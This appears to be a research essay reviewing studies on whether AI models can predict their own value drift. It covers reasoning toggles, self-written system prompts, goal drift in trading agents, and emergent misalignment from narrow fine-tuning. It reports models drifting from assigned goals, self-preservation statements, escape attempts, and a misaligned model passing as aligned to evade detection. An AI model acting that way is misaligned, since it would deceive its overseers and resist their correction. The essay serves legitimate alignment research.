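Suppose a researcher lets this model reason and asks it how often it gives harmful medical advice. "Almost never" would be accurate while reasoning stays on. If the company using the model switched reasoning off to save money, that answer would become badly wrong, even though nobody had retrained the model or changed the questions. A useful forecast therefore has to specify how much the model will reason.

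Kaplan rules out asking the model as a way to detect drift, because the parameters that may have changed also produce its description of itself. This is a good reason not to treat the description as independent evidence, but the description could still be right. Models fine-tuned to take risks have correctly described this habit. A model might therefore notice drift too, although the tendency it would have to notice barely shows in its reasoned answers.

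Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity instead of asking the model about itself. When 75 percent of the advice in the training data was harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had already moved 71 percent as far as it did when all of the advice was harmful. However, training on correct advice alone moved the measure about twice as far as the further shift caused by harmful content, and it did not make the model's behavior less aligned. The measure can therefore detect that a model has changed, but researchers must compare the result with the effect of harmless training to tell whether the change is for the worse.

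### Reasoning and value profiles

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as one of three influences on the values a model expresses, along with its weights and its prompt. The paper uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges ten values in four groups. Openness to change is opposed to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposed to self-transcendence (concern for others).

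The researchers sent each of 106 models 150,000 queries based on 625 scenarios and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They represented each model by a distribution of answers because models often respond differently when asked the same question again. In one test, which involved choosing an emoji for a tweet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changed their answers to more than half of the questions over five attempts. This result is better evidence of unstable judgment than of unstable values.

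Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that each model's answers varied around a fairly stable center. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of people within any one country. This comparison may make the models look more uniform than they are, because it compares repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. A fairer test would compare the model with one person answering the survey many times.

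Some of a model's values are easier to change than others. A different prompt or some written reasoning can shift the flexible ones, while the rigid ones change only if the weights do. A forecast the model makes before reasoning should therefore be more reliable for a rigid value than for a flexible one.

A finding that reasoning changes a model's values is compatible with Kaplan's finding that it makes answers more aligned, because the two studies measure different things. If reasoning moved a model toward self-enhancement and conservation on a values survey, the model would look more ambitious and more cautious. It could still turn down extra computing resources that its task didn't require, which counts as aligned on Kaplan's questions. Valuing conformity more might even make it readier to accept being shut down.

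The studies also use different comparisons. Kaplan compares two fine-tuned models after the same amount of reasoning, so his measure of drift misses any shift that reasoning causes equally in both. The studies would contradict each other only if they found opposite effects of reasoning in the same model on the same questions. Until researchers run that test, we can't conclude from either result whether reasoning makes a model's values better in general.

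A model can sometimes predict how brief reasoning will change its views. In Naphade and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 could partly predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. The result is harder to predict when each conclusion becomes the starting point for the next round of reasoning.

### Models that write their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models a limited ability to modify themselves. Each model began with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). It could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt or reject it. After each adoption, it left a message for its successor, and the process began again. It could also declare that it had finished, which Stroganov calls convergence.

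He ran each of six models three times in each of three modes, for a total of 54 runs. In "freedom" mode the models had no goal, in "happiness" mode their goal was to make themselves happier, and in "improvement" mode it was to make themselves better in whatever sense they chose. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring that it had finished.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs |
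|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

Most of the unfinished runs stopped at a limit of 20 revisions. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 revisions, and it still hadn't finished. The Claude models usually stopped within a few. They also rejected about 70 percent of their own drafts, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o.

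Anyone who knew these results could predict, without asking Claude, whether a new Claude run would stop. For Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, they would also need to know the instructions. A self-forecast would be most useful in those cases, but the models didn't make one before they started. The percentages are rough because each condition had only three runs. A model's tendency to stop may also partly reflect hidden settings chosen by its provider.

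### Stable words and changing words

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as stated values in most runs of every model. They were usually in the first prompt a model wrote, and they remained even in the run with 101 revisions. No model adopted a value that favored deception, manipulation or power-seeking in any mode.

That stability was incomplete. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier one had contained. Claude Sonnet decided that instructions for carrying out its values were unnecessary and cut one prompt to eight words, "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together," which mention neither helpfulness nor uncertainty. Its weights hadn't changed, so it may well have remained just as helpful.

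Other changes affected how a model described itself. In happiness mode, GPT-4o began by saying that an AI doesn't feel emotions as humans do. By the tenth revision it no longer mentioned being an AI, and it ended by finding joy in the "boundless dance of existence". If it had forecast at the start that it would keep describing itself as an AI without human feelings, it would have been wrong.

In Gemini's happiness runs, an outsider could sometimes have forecast such changes. In one run, the model wrote itself a series of characters, each of which criticized the one before. The Weaver, who took pleasure in tying ideas together, appeared three times. The Gardener replaced it each time, once complaining that a tapestry is dead and does not grow. An observer who had seen the cycle once would have had reason to expect the Gardener, even though a Weaver asked about its future might sincerely have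 expected to remain content.

Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values outside the editing process. In each case, the values in the model's final prompts resembled its own answers more closely than any other model's answers. This is the study's best evidence that a report of present values can help predict what a model will write about itself later. Knowing which model wrote a prompt seems to help only modestly, though. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of value words, final prompts from the same model overlapped by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.48 for prompts from different models.

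### What the prompts say and what the models do

Stroganov warns that the study measures values in the text of the prompts, not in the models' behavior. A model could keep the word "honesty" through a hundred revisions while becoming less honest, or delete it without changing its behavior. Continued use of the word is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay honest.

Stroganov did check one kind of claim against behavior, the model's explanation of why a new prompt it had adopted in improvement mode would make it better. For a sample of these changes, he took a question the model had used in its own testing and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The model, running on the old prompt, then judged the answers without being told which prompt had produced each. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when he reversed the order of the answers.

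| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described its fiftieth prompt as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly swapped adjectives and headings. It could not reliably prefer the new answer in any of the 20 sampled changes. GPT-5.1 more often preferred the answer from the prompt it had discarded, usually because that answer was shorter and more concrete. Claude Opus did better, but most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt rather than later revisions.

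The model judged its own answers in this test, so the results can't establish whether they really improved, but its judgment is still useful for checking its self-forecasts. GPT-4o had predicted an improvement that it couldn't recognize when it saw the answers without labels. None of the 631 notes and explanations the models wrote mentioned that a difference between two test answers might be due to chance. A model that treats one conversation as conclusive will be too confident about what its next revision will do.

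### Agents that revise their values while working

In Stroganov's experiment, nothing outside the model rewarded any particular prompt. The agents that Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) studied in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* had a score to improve. Claude Opus 5 worked on a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour, each starting from the code left by the last. Before every session it read a short statement of values based on one of Schwartz's four groups. The openness statement told it to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones, and the conservation statement told it to reuse proven methods. One control group instead read a sentence saying that it had no values, and another read irrelevant text of similar length.

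In the main experiment, the agents couldn't change their values, and the statements had clear effects. On one task, a programming-contest problem that involved drawing a polygon, every openness agent ended up with a more flexible search method, while every conservation agent kept to a simpler one that worked column by column. All ten openness runs also scored higher than all ten conservation runs. An agent could have read its statement and correctly predicted what kind of program it would write.

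The researchers then repeated the polygon task with agents that could edit their statements after each session. The table gives the average final scores.

| Starting values | Values fixed | Values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
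| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,000 points to 20,000. Openness agents did significantly worse than before and conservation agents significantly better, while the other groups showed no detectable change. Some narrowing is expected by chance, because the best and worst groups in one experiment tend to be less extreme in the next.

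The difference in performance narrowed, but the agents may not have come to share the same values, since two agents can get similar scores for different reasons. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had grown to several times their original length and become highly specific to the task. An agent that started with a general preference for boldness may have ended with something closer to a list of tips for drawing polygons. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the revised statements would affect the agents' work on other tasks.

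The scores still show roughly how useful a forecast based on the original values would have been. With fixed values, openness agents beat the agents without values by 21,707 points. When both groups could edit their statements, the lead was 4,867, about 22 percent as large. Conservation agents kept about 40 percent of their original disadvantage. An agent that predicted its performance from its starting values would therefore have been more accurate if it had moved its prediction most of the way toward the average for agents without values.

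The experiment provides less evidence about values that an agent might have a reason to remove. Agents were allowed to raise their scores through either boldness or caution. Their safety rules, such as leaving the scoring system alone, were outside the part of the file they could edit, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would rewrite one of those rules to get a better score.

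## Evidence of change over long tasks and further training

The coding agents that Liang and colleagues studied rewrote their values on purpose, but an agent can also change without anyone deciding that it should. During a long task, everything it reads and writes accumulates in its context, the text it uses to produce its next output, so its behavior can change even though its weights stay the same. Further training changes the weights and often shifts values that the trainers weren't thinking about.

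Most experiments on long tasks track a goal that the experimenters wrote into the agent's instructions. If an agent told to cut a fund's emissions stops doing so, it may have lost track of its instructions while its trained values stayed the same. This would contradict a forecast of how the agent would behave, but it is weak evidence that its values changed.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the stocks that served one goal worked against the other. As the agent traded, news articles and emails from colleagues and investors pressed it toward the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. Let φ_b be the share of its budget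 that an agent puts into the right stocks when left alone, and φ_e the share under pressure. Drift is then

max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent that goes from 80 percent to 60 percent has a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its one and only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The most effective emails appealed to values the models already had from training, for instance by arguing that a change of strategy would help pension funds. In those runs, a trained tendency to be helpful may have stayed constant and pulled the agent away from its instructions.

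In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit first, as a step toward reducing emissions later. They then had to notice when they had met a set condition, switch back and sell their polluting stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 trading quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, and was only slightly slow to sell in the most difficult conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents failed more often by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

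Growing distance from the instructions doesn't seem to explain most of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift mostly fell to low levels. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier turns with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of turns. This suggests that agents imitate what they have already done, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, an agent that forecasts its conduct at the start of a task has to predict the actions it will take along the way, because they will partly determine what it does later.

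The researchers also asked the agents to state their goals at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs, so the answers broadly matched the drift. But the agents answered after any drift had happened, and an agent that can report a change afterward may not have been able to predict it.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason first generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

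Several of the other models identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In the version where the goal changed, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Asking these agents what their goal was would therefore not have revealed the problem. Unclear instructions explain part of this failure, since GPT-5-mini also fell short until the researchers stated that the requirement covered existing holdings.

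A model's own history can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. They also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to rank patients, and concluded that the influence of an inherited history depends heavily on the environment. An agent's forecast that it will keep to its assigned goal could therefore be right when it starts from scratch but wrong when it takes over someone else's work.

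### Opinions that move with debate and reading

A long context can also change views that nobody assigned to the model. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on a subject, had them debate or read about it, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might. The table shows how often the models' statements and actions changed.

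| Model | Statements after debate | Actions after debate | Statements after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

These figures don't show that debate changes models more than reading does, because the debates were about moral dilemmas and risky requests, while the reading was about politics. The results also show that a model's statements and actions can change by different amounts. When GPT-5 did its own research on political topics, it changed 1.7 percent of its stated positions and 9.9 percent of its actions. When another model did the persuading, stated views mostly settled within a few rounds while actions kept changing, so a model questioned early in the conversation could give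 a sincere answer that soon no longer predicted its actions well.

These rates probably overstate how unstable the models' views are in general. For the risky requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases that one model accepted and another refused, which are likely to be close calls. Some of the change may also be ordinary variation between attempts. And a model that hears a good argument should sometimes change its mind, as Armstrong's ideal learner does.

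Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found much less change. They created about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss subjects such as retirement ages and unions in roughly 4,000 conversations. After each conversation, a persona stored a summary and a note on whether it wanted to revise its values. Depending on the model, 2 to 7 percent of personas drifted substantially.

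However, more than half of the personas never expressed their assigned values. If only the others could drift, the rate among them would be up to about twice as high, which is still low. The measure was also coarser than the one Geng and colleagues used. It placed each persona at a high, medium or low level on two broad dimensions, so a persona could change its mind about the retirement age without changing level. The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that a model's forecast of its general outlook may be more likely to remain accurate over a long conversation than its forecast of its position on a contested case.

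Evidence from deployed chatbots is harder to interpret. Some users have described chatbots that came to call themselves self-aware and said they wanted to survive, and observers have speculated that stored memories of earlier conversations contributed. People share these conversations because they are striking, so we can't tell from them how common such behavior is. The accounts also don't include a forecast from the start of the conversation to check. A new self-description also may not mean new values, as with GPT-4o's joyful prompts in Stroganov's experiment.

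### Which stage of training sets a model's views

Value shifts caused by further training are stored in the model's weights, so they don't depend on a particular conversation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at regular intervals during fine-tuning. They measured a model's values on a topic as the proportions of supportive, neutral and opposing answers.

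The largest changes came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The researchers compared two widely used sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9 percent of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged.

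People mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. Yet someone who read the examples could have guessed the direction of the change. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

Developers often follow this stage with preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred kind more likely. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms for this on two standard datasets. The training usually had little effect on the models' views, although one algorithm raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. They suspected that the preferred and rejected replies differed more in style than in values, so they wrote pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive reply was always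 the preferred one, one algorithm, DPO, raised supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. Another, PPO, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect. To forecast how such training will change its views, a model needs to know what the pairs contain and which algorithm the developer will use.

### How narrow training spreads

Reading the training data is less helpful when training has effects far beyond the data's subject. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned on topics unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaplan's models trained on bad medical advice are another example.

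Further training can also reduce the honesty that self-forecasts depend on. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 percent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Before this training, the model could have sincerely predicted that it would keep giving honest answers. A developer who checked that prediction by asking the fine-tuned model would have been relying on a less honest model's answers.

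Such training doesn't always have this result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training earlier avoided misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of task performance. Two copies of a model trained on the same data could therefore end up with different values if one trained for longer.

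The result from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model suggests that there is no firm size threshold, but the studies used different data and tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cutoff. A forecast of "10 percent misaligned" therefore means little unless it specifies the measurement method.

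Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior more broadly. Some think that pretraining has already taught the model to represent a misaligned character, and that fine-tuning makes the model more like that character. Others emphasize the intentions implied by the training data, or the training process itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that a general shift toward misbehavior fits the training examples better and is more stable than a change confined to the task.

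*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strongly supports the first explanation. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's activations and blocked them throughout fine-tuning, which reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding those directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. This suggests that how a model changes under such training depends partly on something already inside it.

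If so, a model's later values may be partly determined before the training begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. But the researchers measured these activations from outside. A model could use them to forecast its own values only if it could report them and knew what kind of training was coming.

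### When published forecasts become training data

A forecast can also shape later models by entering their training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on datasets that differed only in their text about AI, then gave the models dilemmas with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one dilemma, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

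| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents, which included news articles, research papers and fiction, described AIs in situations like those in the first column. The documents about aligned AIs also improved answers to questions the documents hadn't covered, but those about misaligned AIs did not make such answers worse. All the models then received the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly,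 the model trained on more documents about misaligned AIs also chose better than the one trained on ordinary data.

Suppose a developer publishes an assistant's forecast that it would make its successor loyal to itself. Later models may learn from the forecast and from articles about it, and one may give the same answer partly because it learned from them that AIs do this. That answer would not independently confirm the forecast, even though it would seem to. A forecast of good conduct could similarly make later models more likely to predict good conduct.

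One published forecast is unlikely to have much effect. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training data, or roughly 5 billion tokens in the main stage. A forecast of 1,000 tokens would need 5 million copies or retellings to match that. Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit from 500 million tokens added at the end of pretraining, but that still equals half a million copies. A large public discussion of what AIs will do could more plausibly influence models than any one statement, and removing most existing text about AI did change the models' choices.

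The models in this experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and answered single questions with two options, so it isn't clear how much the documents would affect a larger, more capable agent on a long task. The documents about aligned AI also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, so later training could still undo whatever they taught.

### Recording a forecast before the change

To directly test a model's forecast of how its values will change, researchers have to record the forecast, change the model and compare the result with the forecast. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for supervised fine-tuning in *Alignment Forecasting*. They gave a model 100 examples from a training dataset and a description of a failure such as deception or sycophancy, and asked for the probability that training on the dataset would make the failure more common. They then fine-tuned the model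 and measured how often it picked the misaligned answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. They counted the failure as having emerged only if this rate rose significantly and by more than it would have after harmless training.

Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts by how well they separated cases where a failure emerged from cases where it didn't. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a failure received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1.

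| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that would undergo the training | 0.448 |
| Frontier models given the same kind of prompt | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| A system that combines a reading of the data with past results | 0.801 |

The self-forecasts had no detectable value. The test had 426 cases, about 22 percent of which were failures that emerged, so the standard error for a score near chance is roughly 0.03, and the forecasts may not have been worse than guessing. The result is also weak evidence that the models lacked self-knowledge in particular. Chen and colleagues point out that the models they trained were weaker than the frontier forecasters and may have been worse at forecasting in general. The self-forecasting prompt was also a copy of the one for outside forecasters, so a model may have treated the question as an exercise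 about some other AI.

A model's current behavior was a misleading guide to how training would change it. The rate at which it already chose the misaligned answer scored only 0.410 as the sole predictor. One likely reason is that the task was to predict an increase, and a model that rarely misbehaves has more room to get worse. So even an accurate statement such as "I hardly ever flatter users" would be poor evidence that fine-tuning won't make flattery more common.

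The best system had another model search the whole dataset and rate how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehavior. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often each failure had emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or failure. So in this setting, most of the useful information was in the training data, and a model could not have obtained it even by knowing its own dispositions perfectly. Chen and colleagues trained on datasets of only 1,000 examples, and they warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match open-ended behavior.

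Forecasters may do better when they learn how their earlier forecasts turned out. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes agents that predict the effect of each change to themselves and revise the predictor after seeing the result. On a programming benchmark, revised predictors had lower error than the versions they might replace in 19 of 28 comparisons. These agents predicted their task performance, which gives quick, clear feedback and is easier to score than honesty.

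A stronger version of the experiment by Chen and colleagues would add the test for privileged access that Binder and colleagues used. Each of several models with similar abilities would forecast how the same training would change itself and the others. The developer would have to keep the forecasts out of the training data, because Blandfort and Pawar found that teaching a model to predict its behavior also changes that behavior. The developer could also collect forecasts for several datasets and then pick one dataset at random for the training, to imitate a future in which nobody has yet chosen the training.

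The same design would work for long tasks. Before the first trade, researchers could ask an investment agent what share of its holdings would serve its assigned goal after 64 quarters. They could also ask a second agent, given the same instructions, to predict the first agent's actual share. They could run the test once with a clean history and once with an inherited one. If the first agent gave different forecasts for the two histories and both were roughly right, it would have some ability to predict how its surroundings change it.

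## Ways to get more reliable forecasts

Catching lies would make AI forecasts more reliable, but it would leave honest mistakes in place. Suppose developers had a perfect lie detector that flagged any statement an assistant didn't believe. They ask 100 assistants whether they would ever manipulate a user, and all 100 say no. Seventy believe this and are right, 20 believe it and are wrong, and 10 know that they would and are lying. The detector exposes the 10 liars, and excluding their answers cuts the share of false answers from 30 percent to about 22 percent. The detector can't reduce the share any further, because the remaining 90 assistants all believe what they said.

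Real detectors may do worse. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes for inner conflict can miss harmful beliefs that a model sincerely holds. Making sincere mistakes rarer requires other methods.

### Better questions

"Would you ever manipulate a user?" asks about every situation at once. A developer could instead name a condition and ask for a rate, such as how often in 1,000 conversations the assistant would secretly use a tool that changes what users want, if it had one. If B is the bad behavior and c a condition the assistant might be in, its overall rate is

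P(B) = Σ P(c) · P(B | c).

Suppose the assistant has the tool in one conversation in 1,000 and would misuse it in 40 percent of those. Its overall rate of misuse is 0.04 percent, so "almost never" is an accurate answer. If the company then gives the tool to every user, the rate rises to 40 percent. A conditional forecast of 40 percent is right both before and after the change. The company decides who gets the tool, so it can supply P(c) itself and ask the assistant only for the conditional rate, which depends on the assistant's disposition.

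The triggers that Pan lists, such as a real chance to take control, are good ones to ask about. A developer could also ask the assistant which conditions are most likely to change its conduct, and how likely it is to change under conditions it hasn't listed. Asking about new situations helps only if someone can describe them. Nobody can ask about a password they don't know exists, and reading about an opportunity may not affect the assistant the way a real one would.

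Also asking a model about AI agents in general takes little extra effort, and Blandfort and Pawar found that it made models' estimates less flattering and, on average, closer to the truth. It works poorly for unusual models. An outside analyst who has the model's test record is another useful check.

Developers can also score the forecasts that they are able to test. One common penalty is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is p, the expected penalty is

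(f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when f equals p. With a true rate of 40 percent, a flat "no" has an expected penalty of 0.40 and an honest 40 percent has one of 0.24. But the second term depends on the behavior itself and vanishes when p is 0 or 1. A model that trains on this score can therefore do better by becoming more predictable, whether by never misusing the tool or by always misusing it. Good scores on safe tests also don't show that the model's forecasts about dangerous situations are any good.

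Developers should also ask the model for a new forecast after every significant change, such as further training, a new tool, a longer memory or less time to reason. Each forecast then has to cover less change. However, a change may also make the model less honest or less perceptive, so developers should keep the old forecasts and compare both old and new with what the model does.

A developer can also check an assistant's forecasts by asking about the same event repeatedly. Suppose the developer asks the assistant every month how likely it is to deceive an auditor in December, and the answers are 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16 percent. An ideal forecaster that expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it. A single rising series could be due to a run of surprising news. But if the assistant's forecasts of misconduct usually rise as the date approaches, its early forecasts are too low and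 the developer should adjust them upward.

### Reflecting before deployment

Developers can have a model reflect and observe how its views change, instead of asking it to predict where reflection would lead. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd suggests doing this during training and safety tests. Experimenters would have a model reason about its goals, then compare its stated beliefs and behavior before and after. Current models may not reflect very deeply on their own, so a second model could interrupt with Socratic questions, ethical paradoxes or hostile arguments. The experimenters would vary the length of the conversation, the task and the model.

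Herd tried one such session with Claude Opus 4.1. The model needed a lot of prodding, but he thought it could produce many of his arguments on its own. It also raised, more or less unprompted, the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Because he had put many of his concerns to it as questions, the session shows that the model could follow this reasoning but doesn't show that it would reason this way at work.

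Developers could run these sessions on copies, so that the deployed model doesn't adopt a conclusion they only wanted to predict. The difficulty is covering enough lines of thought. If a copy reaches a particular conclusion with probability p in each session, the chance that n independent sessions all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Running many sessions finds common outcomes easily but can miss rare ones. Herd cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 entered what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of some automated evaluations. A test of 50 sessions would miss an outcome that common only about 1 time in 1,000. But a test of 1,000 sessions would miss a conclusion reached in 1 of every 10,000 sessions about 90 percent of the time, and a million deployed agents would reach it about 100 times. Herd raises the concern that one occurrence might be enough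 if the agent can remember its conclusion.

Reflection might also make later forecasts easier by settling the model's goals. An agent with several open-ended goals may notice that they compete for its effort, and that changing its mind later could keep it from achieving any of them. It then has a reason to rank them and bind its future self to the ranking. Herd once hoped that this would preserve the goals developers had given a model, but he now thinks this is unlikely by default. An agent about to fix its priorities permanently would also make any misreading of them permanent, so it has a strong reason to check first what they really are.

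Another option is to train the model toward the conclusions its developers want. Herd's follow-up essay of January 2026, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, compares this to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network that has seen only metal forks with three to five tines may fail on a wooden one with two. Similarly, a model that has learned ethics from short chats may fail when it has to decide how to run the world. Herd would add a small share of varied scenarios about such decisions to the training data. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model meets a strong argument that its goal isn't the one in its instructions.

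This may fail if it amounts to lying to a capable reasoner. Herd imagines developers who train a system to seek power ruthlessly, and then train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. He expects that a strong reasoner would decide it had been mistaken about its goals. But if the rest of training leaves the system's goals unclear, the extra examples could legitimately settle the question. The examples may also make tests of the system less reliable. A commenter believed that Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that this had made the model better at recognizing evaluations.

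An Anthropic experiment gives the tiebreaker some support. Anthropic trained two models on different written specifications. One specification explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the other explained it by pro-American values. Anthropic then fine-tuned both models on the same chats expressing the cheese preferences, and each model generalized to the value in its own specification. The two meanings of "helpful" pose the same kind of problem, because the assistant's training rewards both equally. If a specification can settle which one the assistant learns, anyone who has read it can make a better forecast.

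The effect may not last through the rest of a realistic training process. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of some of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The documents made no detectable difference on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Whenever the tests differed from the training situations, further reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the documents. The two results don't directly conflict, because these documents included stories about AIs, while the specifications in Anthropic's experiment gave a reason for a particular preference.

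### Telling a model that it is misaligned

If developers' tests show that a model will misbehave in a situation where it expects to behave well, they could correct its forecast by telling it. Pan suggests a system prompt that names the misaligned goal and includes evidence the model can check. More cautiously, developers could discuss the matter with a few isolated copies and see how they react. Developers could also inform the model indirectly, by letting it remember what other copies did or training it to introspect. Those who preferred to keep it ignorant would instead hide such information, for example the logs of its escape attempts during experiments.

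Pan sees two main risks in telling a model what its developers have learned about its goals. A model that only suspects it has some long-term goal may keep its options open, but one that knows the goal can pursue it more consistently and aggressively. Also, a misaligned model that hopes to pass as aligned has a reason to do good work, and it could lose that reason once it knows its developers have found it out.

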